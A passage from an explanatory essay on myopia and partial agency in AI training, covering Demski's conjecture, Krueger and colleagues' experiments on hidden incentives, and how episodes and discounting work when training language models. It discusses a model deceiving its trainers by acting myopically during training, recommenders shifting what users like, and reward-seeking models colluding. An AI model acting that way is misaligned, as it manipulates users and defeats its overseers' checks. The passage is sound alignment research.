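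Demski himself gave a reason to doubt the conjecture. An agent that wants to bind its later choices will often make itself more consistent. If many kinds of agents tend to do this, it shouldn't be very hard to design a training process that starts them off. The earlier example of an agent that rewrites its own program suggests a limit, because that agent can become more consistent and still two-box with a predictor that relies on an old copy of it. The conjecture is also hard to test, because Demski left open what "learning to take" an improvement means.

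In a comment on *Partial Agency*, written before Demski had stated the conjecture, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, described a learner that would reach full agency if anyone could run it. The learner sits outside the universe and simulates all of history, including the agent's actions. It computes the agent's reward at the end, uses that to improve the agent, and repeats the process until the agent can't do any better. The learner doesn't discount, since any preference for earlier rewards belongs in the final calculation. If something in the simulated history learns to predict the agent, the final reward reflects the effects of being predictable, so the agent comes to act as functional decision theory recommends.

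Shah didn't offer this as a practical design. A real learner is part of the world it learns about and can't use whole histories as examples. It learns from fragments, such as single questions or episodes, and most methods treat these as independent, so the training process can't credit an action in one fragment with its effects in another. Shah thought partial agency results from what such learners have to leave out. On this view, his example limits the conjecture to learners inside the world but doesn't refute it.

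Demski at first agreed that the assumption of independence was the cause, but changed his mind because of Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that doesn't make the assumption. It considers every computable hypothesis and gives more probability to those that are simple and have predicted well. Suppose the leading hypothesis makes a poor forecast in order to make later events more predictable. A less probable hypothesis that always forecasts as accurately as it can will also predict those later events well, without having made the poor forecast. It therefore gains probability relative to the leader, until the leader can no longer affect the overall forecast. Shah answered that he had meant independence only as an especially clear case.

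Another commenter thought evolutionary algorithms might escape the problem. These algorithms keep a population of models, test them, and copy the most successful. A model that made later tests easier would do well on those tests and spread. Demski objected that the method needs an environment that designers can simulate and restart, whereas a robot that learns as it goes gets only one history. The argument also overlooked that the models compete with each other. If one model makes the next batch of data easier to predict, the data becomes easier for every model in the population, so the one that made the sacrifice gains no advantage over the rest. The commenter accepted this in November 2019 and withdrew the argument.

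Hubinger objected that a program for a full agent may be shorter than one for a partial agent, because ignoring some channels of influence while using others is mathematically odd. Many training methods seem to favour simpler solutions. Soft episode boundaries wouldn't screen out a full agent, because one with a discounted objective, or one that was deceiving its trainers, could behave myopically during training. Demski agreed that full agents might appear in practice because they are simpler. But he thought the advantage would be temporary if training kept penalising manipulation, because the manipulative models would eventually lose. His conjecture is about the eventual outcome, so even if it's true, we can infer little from it about a system whose training stops much earlier.

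### Cooperation at a discount factor of zero

Krueger and colleagues' 2020 experiments give early evidence about which training methods lead agents to use channels they otherwise leave unused. In one experiment, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its past self, with rewards that make the earlier comparison with a record predictor exact.

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
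|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | ½ |
| Defect | −1 | −½ |

Multiplying these rewards by 10 and adding 10 gives the version with M = 10 and k = 5, in which the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. A discount factor of 0 corresponds to unlimited spacing between meetings. By the spacing argument, the agent should defect every time and earn −½ per round, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 0.

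The basic learner had one adjustable parameter, its probability of defecting, and couldn't observe its previous choice. It learned by REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Krueger and colleagues trained this learner with and without a second layer of training, and also tried Q-learning without the second layer.

| Training method, with a discount factor of 0 | Result |
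|---|---|
| REINFORCE alone | Defects almost always |
| REINFORCE with population-based training | Often cooperates if the population is large and the intervals are short |
| REINFORCE with an outer layer that maximises the total reward of the last T rounds | Cooperates, but only if T is more than 1 |
| Q-learning alone, exploring 10% of the time | Mostly cooperates in 10 of 30 runs, given a favourable start |

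The populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners. Large ones are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer layer to copy, and short intervals give that layer more chances to do so. Selection over several rounds could explain the cooperation, but population-based training produced it even when each interval lasted a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer layer also exploited a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be in the better state when its score counts. An agent that refrains from pressing the button because it probably refrained last time relies on the same correlation.

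They explain the Q-learning result in a similar way. The learner does most of its cooperating in periods when it usually cooperates, so its average reward for cooperating mostly reflects rounds that followed cooperation. Its average for defecting mostly reflects rounds that followed defection. In the cooperative runs, both averages settled at about −0.07 and the learners cooperated 80–90% of the time. The earlier balancing calculation for the switching learner gives similar figures, about −0.05 and 89%, if the learner explores by picking one of the two actions at random. In some runs, the learner was still cooperating after 50,000 rounds. But the effect is fragile. The learner had to start with an invented memory of receiving −½ for defecting, and its first round had to follow cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always came to defect.

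The results also show why the withdrawn argument about evolutionary algorithms failed. In these experiments each learner had its own copy of the game, so a cooperator received the benefits of its restraint and selection could favour it. In the withdrawn argument the whole population shared those benefits. Krueger and colleagues also tested what they call context swapping, which moves learners among copies of the game and so spreads the benefits across the population. It reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the basic learner, though populations of ten with one-round intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

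A supervised task showed the same pattern. The learner had to predict two random quantities that both averaged zero, so its best forecast for each was zero. Forecasting above 0.5 for the second quantity removed the randomness from the first on the next round. Ordinary training kept both forecasts at zero, while population-based training with large populations often pushed the second above 0.5.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner and caused larger changes in what users liked and which users kept coming back. These larger changes appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping didn't help in this simulation, perhaps because the audiences became so different that a recommender suited to one no longer suited another. All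 of these environments were small and built to contain the incentive, so they show that a training method can reveal it but not how often that happens in deployed systems.

The spacing argument shows what is best by an agent's discounted rewards. But a learner with those rewards won't necessarily defect, since it may be optimising something slightly different from the objective its designer wrote down.

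### Discounting and episodes in language models

Reinforcement learning has traditionally used either a fixed discount factor over a continuing stream of experience or separate episodes. Pitis noted in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that nobody had shown fixed discounting to be suitable for general-purpose use. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1, which means they don't discount. The total reward is still finite because every response ends.

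In the usual description, for example in *Hista and Numca* (2026), the state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the only reward comes when the response ends. As *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) observes, this makes the task equivalent to a bandit problem, in which a learner makes one choice (here, the whole response) and receives one reward.

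A discount factor below 1 would push the model toward short answers. At 0.999 per token, a correct answer would be worth 0.37 at its first token if it were 1,000 tokens long and 0.14 if it were 2,000. But discounting wouldn't recreate Demski's puzzle if the reward still came only at the end. Suppose a model met a predictor several times within one response and received its total winnings when the response ended. Every dollar would be discounted equally, so the number of tokens between the meetings wouldn't matter unless the model's choices changed the length of the response.

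In standard training, where an episode ends matters more than how far apart the problems are. Training credits an action only with the reward from its own episode, which corresponds to the episodic weights in Demski's formalism. If ten meetings with a record predictor fall in one episode and the first box is full, the highest-scoring response is to take one box nine times and both boxes the last time. If each meeting is a separate episode, the next million has no weight, even if it is only a minute away, so two-boxing scores higher every time.

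The end of an episode can be hard to identify. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which need not match a single transcript. If developers train a model to check its own work and reward the check separately, the work and the check are different episodes. If several transcripts together determine one reward, they form a single episode. The post also distinguishes a model that seeks reward for the whole episode from one that seeks the discounted return on its present action. In Demski's terms, the first has episodic weights and the second has exponential weights. The two behave identically when there is one reward at the end and no discounting, but technical details such as limits on the size of each update can make them behave differently.

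Training on questions with fixed answers also lacks a predictor, so it doesn't test the argument. The need for a predictor is easier to meet when a model interacts with people, other models or copies of itself that know how it tends to behave. A discount factor of 1 doesn't prevent defection in that case. When a predictor reads the policy, methods such as REINFORCE still adjust the probability of one-boxing while treating the contents of the box as given, so they follow the slope of −k and move towards two-boxing. According to a later comment under *Open Problems with Myopia*, current methods will likewise teach reward-seeking models to defect in Prisoner's Dilemmas and not to pay Parfit's driver, if training includes such situations, whereas selection among whole policies could lead models to collude. For the prediction about collusion, the comment cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues,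 whose cooperative learners had at most a few adjustable parameters in the games that resemble Newcomb's problem.
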